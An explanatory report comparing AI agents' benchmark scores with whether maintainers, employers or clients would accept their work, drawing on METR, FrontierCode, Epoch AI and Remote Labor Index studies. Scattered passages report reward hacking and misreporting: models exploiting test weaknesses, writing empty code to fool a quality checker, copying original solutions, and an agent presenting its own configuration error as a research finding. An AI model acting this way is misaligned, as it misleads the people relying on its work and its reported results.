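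For the four passing patches, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the developers took per issue. A patch that isn't mergeable can therefore save time, as long as reading and understanding it doesn't take up the time saved. The estimates are rough because the researchers made them by comparing each patch with the human solution. The passing patches may also have been for shorter issues than average.

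Both projects are also mature and have high standards that many programmers don't need to meet. The agent's instructions didn't mention documentation, which may explain why some of it was missing. The instructions did include running the project's formatting checks, but 11 of the 15 patches still had formatting or typing errors.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In the larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR had four active maintainers review 296 patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed,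 to check whether good patches were failing the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. The researchers removed leftover debugging files beforehand and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Ignoring missing tests favoured the agents, since all four passing patches in the earlier study had too few tests.

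The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This matters because reviewers may judge the same code differently if they think an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept changes without further explanation once the changes had passed the automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 people rated AI-generated changes lower than human ones and 21 rated them higher. The question about AI always came second, so the paper treats the difference as an upper limit. In an experiment in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), people chose between two patches, both written by models. Participants were somewhat inclined to switch to the other patch if it was labelled as human-written, though most ignored the labels.

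METR's blinding wasn't perfect. AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and the human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have remembered some of them.

### The human baseline

Maintainers can also reject good work, because some of their decisions are matters of taste. To measure this, METR gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68%. But on average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many rejections were over small points.

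The researchers therefore report each model's result as a percentage of the human one. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests. The average gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it (standard error 2.7). Together, those two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

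| Measure | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | about 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers | about 23% |
| Accepted by maintainers, adjusted | about 33% |

So maintainers turned down about 60% of the patches that passed the tests, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, the true share of mergeable patches is below 33%. If they recognised some of the human patches and judged them leniently, the baseline is too high and the true share is above 33%. METR's margins of error also leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, the real acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere between 54% and 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its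 size is much less certain than the standard error suggests.

The adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores under a more lenient standard, which counted every passing patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, so maintainers' fussiness about final details doesn't fully explain the gap.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could mean that the project has higher standards or that the reviewer does.

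METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This may still be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which found overly strict tests in about 49 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20% and the 31 patches weren't a random sample. Correcting for the observed rate hardly changed METR's results.

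### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: they didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, they broke other code, or they worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could improve the benchmark by catching false passes, such as patches that don't resolve the issue, but no ordinary test will catch a patch that is needlessly long.

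The reasons patches fell short changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches with faults in core functionality. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in patches accepted, but many attempts went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. Neither the merge rate nor the test score alone would show this progress toward the maintainers' standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

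GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches, 61 and 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. A team comparing only their test scores would have missed this difference.

### Did the gap grow?

Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers included only models that were the best available at their release. On scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls this weak evidence of a difference in trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks drops from about 50 minutes to 8 when maintainers do the grading, but METR's time horizon estimates are also too noisy to compare trends.

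The gap between the pass rate and the share of attempts maintainers would accept may have grown in percentage points without the passing patches getting any worse. If maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass, the gap is 20 points when 40% of attempts pass and 40 points when 80% pass. In METR's sample, the pass rate rose from about 32% to 66% in 15 months, or about 27 points a year. If the adjusted share of passing patches that maintainers accept had stayed at its average of 58%, the gap would have grown by about 11 points a year, slightly more than METR observed. The data are therefore consistent with agents passing more tests while the quality of their passing patches stayed about the same.

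The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and concludes that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It compares three ways of fitting METR's merge rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. It fits each to four of the five models and uses the result to predict the fifth model's merge rate. The constant had the lowest average squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the line (0.0129).

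This is a useful warning against reading a trend into five points, but it can't support such a strong conclusion. Those errors correspond to typical misses of about 10, 11 and 11 percentage points, so the three fits are almost equally good. The method also disadvantages the line, which has to extrapolate when the oldest or newest model is left out. A commenter on the post objects that the sample mixes companies' flagship models with mid-range ones, which could hide an improvement in either group.

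### One attempt, old issues and no automatic checks

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The human patches in the baseline were finished versions that the projects had already merged. METR says that the 68% and the 23% therefore don't compare people with agents on equal terms. It does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and it says better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. The study measures how far a test score overstates what an agent delivers on its first try.

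The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change. The issues were old, and a project's standards can change over time. The baseline corrects for some of this, because the human patches went through the same review. But it can't correct for the agents having no chance to respond to feedback. On a live project, an agent could see a failed style check and fix the error before a maintainer looked at the patch.

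Repeated exposure to the same issues doesn't seem to have affected maintainers' judgments. They saw up to six patches for an issue, in separate rounds, and were no stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

The share of agents' pull requests that get merged on GitHub reflects real conditions, but it is hard to interpret. Many merges involve little visible scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. Rejections can also have nothing to do with the code's quality. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers closed some pull requests because they object to AI on principle or because the code looked AI-generated, and they closed most without giving a reason. These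 problems may help explain why field studies disagree. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that some studies found lower acceptance rates for agents than for humans and others found higher ones, even though many used the same dataset.

A merge doesn't prove that the code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. A maintainer can easily see that a patch is untidy by reading it, but may have to run it to learn that it doesn't make the software faster.

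### Newer models and FrontierCode

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller publications that runs to November 16, 2026, includes no repeat of the study with later models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote down what they would require before merging a solution, so nobody has to review every new patch.

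Some of these requirements are blockers. Failing one would stop a merge, and the attempt scores zero. Others, such as readability, affect the score only if the attempt meets every blocker. Hidden tests check how the code behaves. A program runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and an LLM judge assesses style and design.

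In one task, the agent has to replace all of a program's warning messages with calls to a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and then printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the attempts scored zero.

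Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced tasks that require larger changes and have 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs even when the user mentions only one place.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
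|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

An attempt that clears every blocker can score less than 100%, so the share of attempts that clear them all is at least as high as the score. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore met the maintainers' hard requirements in at least 45% of attempts. The models in METR's study did so in about 33%, even after the adjustment, on fixes that averaged only about 17 changed lines. The tasks and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but it would be surprising if today's best agents did no better than those of 2025 under METR's conditions.

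Cognition hasn't published how many of the patches rejected in FrontierCode would have passed ordinary tests, so the benchmark doesn't measure the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info". FrontierCode's requirements may also be stricter than the projects' real standards. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because audits found cases that the merged code had missed. Lu and colleagues report no human baseline like METR's, so their results don't show how often a good human contributor would clear every blocker.

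### Training on rewards that a program can check

In its 2025 study, METR suggested that the way companies train models contributes to the gap. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks each result, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. For code, the program usually runs tests. A tidy patch and a clumsy one earn the same reward if both pass, so this training doesn't favour tidy code. As training continues, the model should improve faster at what tests can check than at what they can't. It may also learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

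Alibaba's Qwen Team makes a broader version of this argument in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Every automatic check is a stand-in for what the user wants, and the harder a developer trains a model to satisfy the check, the more the model exploits any difference between the two. The team argues that a check should be cheap, cover most of what users want, and be hard to exploit, but that most existing methods have only two of these properties. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what users want. LLM judges are cheap and cover more, but a strong model can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers also cover more and are hard to fool, but they are too slow and expensive for training.

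METR's own data offer little support for the idea that the gap is widening, since the share of passing patches that maintainers accepted seems to have been roughly stable. The data are consistent with a weaker claim, that quality is also improving but lags behind pass rates. METR considered this possibility in 2025, when it noted that agents were already making decent, if incomplete, progress on documentation and tests.

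If the gap comes mostly from unstated expectations, prompts that describe the project's conventions and include examples of good patches might close much of it. FrontierCode partly tests this, because its prompts include the project's rules for tests, formatting and style. Claude Opus 4.8 still missed blockers in many of its attempts, though some of those were failures of basic correctness. Nobody seems to have run the cleaner experiment of giving METR's agents better instructions and sending the new patches to the same maintainers.

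The other remedy is to reward quality as well as test results. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge choose among several possible next steps while an agent worked on a task. The judge favoured steps that followed a sensible workflow, gathered useful information, used earlier findings and avoided careless errors. The researchers then trained a model on 500 of the resulting trajectories that had also passed the tests. This model solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks and had fewer bad habits than a model trained on trajectories chosen by tests alone.

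Rewarding a model only for code quality can backfire. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes a model that learned to write empty code or only comments, because an automatic quality checker finds no problems in such code. Tests prevent this, so there is good reason to reward both quality and passing tests.

The Qwen Team did so by using an LLM judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and by monitoring for shortcuts such as looking up the original solution. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If those figures add up to the total pass rate, it fell from 69% to 61% while the agent got much better at the work. But both experiments ultimately measured whether patches passed the tests, so neither shows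 whether maintainers would accept more of them.

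## How do agents do on one organisation's own work?

Most office work has no equivalent of the tests that software maintainers can run before they read a patch. The only grader is the colleague or manager who needs the result. Epoch AI gave agents tasks from its own staff's jobs in February, October and November 2026, and each time the agents' work fell short of what the staff would accept.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

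Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, ran the first test and described it in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho argued that benchmarks have to run automatically and often, so their designers choose tidy tasks that are easy to grade. His main example was GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet Ho saw little effect of AI on the economy. He proposed giving up some rigour for realism. He picked three tasks that people had done at Epoch AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one, and counted a task as complete only if he would use the result himself.

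The first task was to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has more than 40 parameters. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original web page and a description of the graphs it needed. It soon produced a working site that looked good. But many of the site's economic forecasts were far from GATE's, and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing two sets of assumptions. The wrong numbers would have been easy to miss, because Ho remarks that most economists would probably find the site's low growth figures more plausible than the correct ones.

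For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article that Ho had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. It had the survey's questions and results, and several earlier articles as models of style. Its first draft had no graphs or links to sources, skipped some of the survey's questions, and gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark.

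Ho's colleagues normally comment on his drafts, so he gave Claude two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments of one or two sentences each. Claude added the graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and it couldn't fix subtle ones such as text in the wrong part of a graph. The writing was still stilted and often inaccurate. Most of the errors were small, but there were so many that Ho would rather have rewritten the article from scratch.

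The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it read the document one screenshot at a time. Another agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

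Ho then estimated when an agent would succeed at each task on its first try, allowing two rounds of comments for the article:

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | late 2027 |
| Publish an article | 10% | mid-2028 |
| Write an article | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |

Ho finds the article much easier than the website, but he expects AI to master the article later, partly because good writing is hard to measure and therefore hard to train for.

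The forecast for the website already looks cautious. Ho based it partly on METR's time horizons, which he expected to reach about a day by December 2026, and he guessed that the job would take a knowledgeable person several days. The best models' time horizons have since reached about a working week. Agents have also become better at clicking through software, which the publishing task requires. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Mistakes in publishing can do more harm than losing a game, though, because an email to 10,000 people can't be unsent.

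### The Epoch Automation Reports

In October, Epoch AI extended the test from one researcher's tasks to five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. It drew 11 tasks from these areas and gave them to six models. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had to find the relevant information, choose its tools and deliver the work in one attempt without human help.

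In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that each task's rubric lists what Epoch AI would judge in an employee's work. A score of 100% is meant to show that the organisation could acceptably hand the task over to the agent. People graded the results by hand against the organisation's own standards, according to *Kelly Hong*, Epoch AI's page about the lead researcher.

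Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average. But neither completed any task to the employee standard, meaning that Epoch AI would have rejected the work or asked for revisions if a member of staff had submitted it.

An agent with a criterion score of 65% could still have completed several of the 11 tasks if its misses had clustered in the others. They evidently didn't, and the likely reason is that each task combined different kinds of work. The leading agents were good at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples, design an informative experiment or interpret a result. A research report needs both correct figures and a sensible account of what they mean, so an agent that is weak at interpretation will fall short on nearly every report, however well it handles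 the data. (The open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined work.)

Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of the rubric does not put agents 65% of the way to automation, because the items they met may be the easier ones. Pass rates have the same weakness, since an agent that passes only the quickest 60% of tasks has done much less than 60% of the work.

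### An experiment, a graphic and a simple chart

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would have been easy to fix but hard to notice. The agent was evaluating other models and had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce. Current models use much of this budget on reasoning before they answer. GPT-6 Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

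The effect on a result can be large. A model that would answer 80% of questions correctly but gives no answer to 22% of them will appear to score about 62%. Raising the limit takes seconds, but someone then has to rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. The greater danger is that nobody notices the problem, since a manager who read only the write-up would be misled about the models and would have to look at the individual runs to find out why. Agents were also better at suggesting promising research directions than at turning them into workable experiments.

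The graphic's flaws, by contrast, were obvious. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but it put so much information into its graph that the result was hard to understand. One of Epoch AI's designers made a clean, simple chart for the same task. Deleting labels and lines from the agent's version would be quick, but someone would first have to decide what the reader needed to see, which is much of a designer's job. An employee might find it quicker to start again, as Ho would have done with the article.

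Claude Fable 5.1 met the standard on simpler graphics. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because the model could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This affects how to read the main result, because removing tasks once an agent can do them leaves the ones that agents fail. With the chart task included, Claude Fable 5.1 would probably have had at least one acceptable result.

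The chart task also suggests that an employer doesn't need an agent to be perfect before using it. An agent that succeeds "most of the time" still makes some bad charts, but an employee can usually spot one at a glance and ask for another. An agent that designed sound experiments just as often would be much harder to rely on, because checking each experiment takes time and expertise.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this threshold may help explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores. On their account, people hand over a task only when the agent reaches 100%, so a rise from 65% to 90% would change little. That is probably too strict, because they acknowledge that unfinished work can help even if a person has to check and correct it. METR's reviewers also thought that patches they couldn't merge might still save a developer time. To find out whether a 65% result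 saves time, Epoch AI would have to compare the hours its staff spend correcting an agent's work with the hours they spend doing the task themselves.

### The November follow-up

The leading models soon had successors, and in November Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard.

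Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That was five points above October's highest score of 169, which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared, and a sizeable gain for a few weeks. For comparison, Google gained nine points between Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September and Gemini 4 Argon in October, which brought it closer to the leaders than it had been since February.

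The gain may still have made a difference to Epoch AI's work. A model that meets 65% of a rubric and one that meets 95% both fall short of the employee standard, so the verdict could stay the same even after a large improvement. Only the scores on individual items can show such an improvement, and only if the tasks and rubrics don't change. That may be difficult, as a job advertisement from Epoch AI for a similar evaluation role lists updating both as AI improves. Updates keep the test relevant to current models, but 65% on one version and 65% on a harder one would represent different levels of ability.

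The October results also suggest that the index is only a rough guide to performance on this kind of work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index, three points below GPT-6 Astra, but the two tied on the tasks. With so few tasks, however, the tie could easily be luck.

### Realistic tasks, but few of them

The main strength of Epoch AI's method is that it avoids several of the assumptions needed to infer from a benchmark score how well agents do real work. Its staff regularly do these tasks, the agent has to gather its own context, and the people who set the standard know what the work is for. An automatic grader might check whether a graph shows the right numbers, but a designer can also tell whether readers will understand it.

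The sample is small because the tasks are realistic and people have to examine each piece of work, of which eleven tasks and six models make 66. Even if Epoch AI had picked the tasks at random, an agent that did acceptable work on a fifth of the organisation's tasks would still fail all 11 in about 9% of such tests. Epoch AI instead chose tasks that were realistic and open-ended. The results are good evidence that the leading agents couldn't be trusted with this kind of work unsupervised, but they don't show what share of the organisation's work agents could do.

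A larger test would be expensive. Ho estimates that paying experts to complete GDPval's 1,320 tasks would have cost about $700,000, at seven hours per task and $75 an hour, not counting the cost of building and reviewing the tasks. His method takes only an afternoon, and he encourages economists, lawyers and mathematicians to try it on their own jobs. Many such tests would together cover more occupations, though some of the people running them would be stricter, or better at using the tools, than others. Ho says heavier users of AI could probably get more out of the agents than he did.

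Epoch AI is also an unusual employer because it publishes research about AI, so a misleading graph or a false finding could damage its reputation. Another company might use the cluttered graph in an internal meeting, and a bank or a hospital might reject work that Epoch AI would accept.

Graders can be biased if they know that an AI did the work. Ho knew, and he was judging whether an agent could replace him. He might have looked harder for faults than he would in a colleague's draft, or made allowances because he was curious to see the agent succeed. METR reduced this problem by mixing unlabelled human patches with the AI ones. That would be harder with Epoch AI's tasks, because members of a small team may recognise a colleague's style.

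Mixing in human work would also show how often human first drafts are "rejected or revised", a category that covers everything from a useless report to a good one that needs a clearer introduction. Many employees' first drafts come back with comments, and Ho says he usually gets plenty on his own. When METR sent maintainers human patches that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. If Epoch AI's staff would have sent back most first drafts by new employees on the same 11 tasks, the agents' failure to complete any would be much less striking. It would also help to compare scores on individual rubric items, because the agents' 65% average would still suggest a real weakness if new employees typically met 90% of the rubric.

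Success on these tasks also would not mean that an agent could do a whole job. Ho expects people to move on to whatever AI still does badly. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions in advance for its podcast. If AI learned to write better questions, the hard part would become following the conversation and asking good follow-up questions. Ho therefore thinks that forecasts which reduce a job to a few tasks will tend to predict its automation too early.

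### A more favourable account

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, is far more impressed with Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models that fell short in November. He used it before its public release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

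The model succeeded at several tasks on the first try. Mollick asked it to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and detect input from the knob and joystick, and wrote six games.

Mollick also asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time per month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce sample issues. Mollick says he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan in a semester.

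An employer might judge the same work differently. Mollick had asked for a running business but stopped the experiment at a demonstration, partly because he worried that the service would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on didn't exist yet, and the model's own estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. The plan was good by the standard of a class assignment, but nobody found out whether the agent could produce a running business. Mollick suspects the business would need a few hours of human work a week.

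One of Mollick's examples is a website about a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched the course, wrote about each of its 35 major works and annotated the poems with Auden's published comments. It used other agents to criticise the text and check the facts. Mollick found no major errors, and neither did other AI models. He thinks the project would have taken people months.

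The first version was a 15-week course with tests, which Mollick called "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The second was a childish game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident interpretations of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't found any of them by itself. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

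Mollick and Epoch AI describe the same weakness. Claude Fable 5.2 produced an accurate course that few people would enjoy, much as its predecessor had produced a graph with too much information in it. Their verdicts differ largely because they applied different standards. Mollick chose projects that would show what the model could do and could be pleased by whatever it made, whereas Epoch AI needed particular pieces of work that met requirements it had already set.

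Feedback matters just as much. Epoch AI's October test allowed one attempt and no comments, so the Auden website would have failed under those rules because its first version was joyless. An employer who has time to comment may get acceptable work from an agent that fails this test. Agents also seem to have become better at using comments. In February, forty comments were not enough to make Ho's article acceptable, while in November a few were enough for Mollick's website. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks, models and judges were all different and Mollick was not trying to match the house style of an existing publication.

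An agent may be able to criticise its own work. A journalist at the newsletter Platformer tried to replace the columnist Casey Newton with Claude, and gave it a detailed style guide based on the newsletter's archive. Claude still wrote a mediocre column about layoffs at Microsoft, but when the journalist asked it to compare the column with real ones, it criticised its own work surprisingly well. Asking an agent to make such a comparison before it submits anything might catch some of the faults that Epoch AI's staff found. However, Claude Fable 5.1 already had many of Epoch AI's graphics to compare its own with, and it still submitted the cluttered one.

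## Would a paying client accept what an agent delivers?

The Remote Labor Index is broader than Epoch AI's in-house tests, which covered 11 tasks at one employer. It consists of 240 freelance projects, from jewellery design to web games, that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients hire remote workers, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41. The team added some projects from other sources and discarded more than half of the total.

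Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. In one, the client supplies pictures of a new earbud design and wants 3D models and five short animations that show off its features. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, and anything that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many writing projects.

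### How evaluators decide

The agent gets the brief and the files, with an instruction not to ask any questions, and delivers its work once. Evaluators then compare the delivery with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

- A reasonable client would reject the agent's work, because it satisfies the brief less well than the professional's or is much lower in quality.
- A reasonable client would accept it.
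- A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's.

Three evaluators judge each delivery by majority vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they accept the agent's work. They judge the delivery as a whole because Mazeika and colleagues found, when they tried rubrics, that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. The agent may leave out minor things that the professional also left out. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, and evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

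The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts were reliable, because nearly all of them were rejections. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every acceptance, which guards against false passes. Two of them also examined deliveries from 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, however, the true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

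The evaluators also know which delivery is the agent's, and their training covers common AI mistakes, so they may look harder for faults in it.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The table shows how the highest scores rose between October 2025 and July 2026. The rates come from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, and the number of accepted projects is calculated from each rate for a set of 240.

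| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Many of the failures in October 2025 were basic. About 36% of deliveries were incomplete, and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents did better at separating vocals from music, designing logos and coding interactive charts. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all projects, so they were worth less than average.

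By July 2026, the faults were often harder to see. In one project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Claude Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because its prongs were crude and rounded. The Center also showed Fable's animated advertisement and apartment redesign, and judged that a client would not accept any of the three as finished work.

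The Center first gave Claude Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Accepting 35 of 218 projects gives a rate of 16.1%. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

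The Center's results page now gives 15.8%, as does the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), from July 29. That equals 38 out of 240, so the Center probably finished the run and evaluators accepted three of the remaining projects. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but the new figure differs from the earlier one by just 0.3 points.

The leaderboard does not report margins of error. With 240 projects, the margin on a score of 15.8% is about five percentage points either way. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore unlikely to be luck, but Opus's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could be. The July leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher.

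### What changed besides the model

The agents tested in July 2026 had much better working conditions than those tested in October 2025:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 hour by default | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Harness | OpenHands, Scale AI's own harness or a commercial agent | Claude Code or Codex, with control of the screen and mouse |
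| Software | Image, speech and video generators, or a basic desktop | More than 30 professional applications |
| Review before delivery | None by another agent | A critic agent sends work back |

The critic is a separate agent that acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that the critic improves results, but gives no scores for the same models without one.

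Better conditions must account for some of the rise, but probably not most of it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the Center and Scale AI had already extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 3.75%. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both worked in Claude Code with a critic, yet evaluators accepted nearly twice as many of Fable's projects. Fable had three times the budget, but its tokens cost more, and the Center set both budgets so that not too many projects would reach them. The Center could separate the causes by running an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, under the July conditions.

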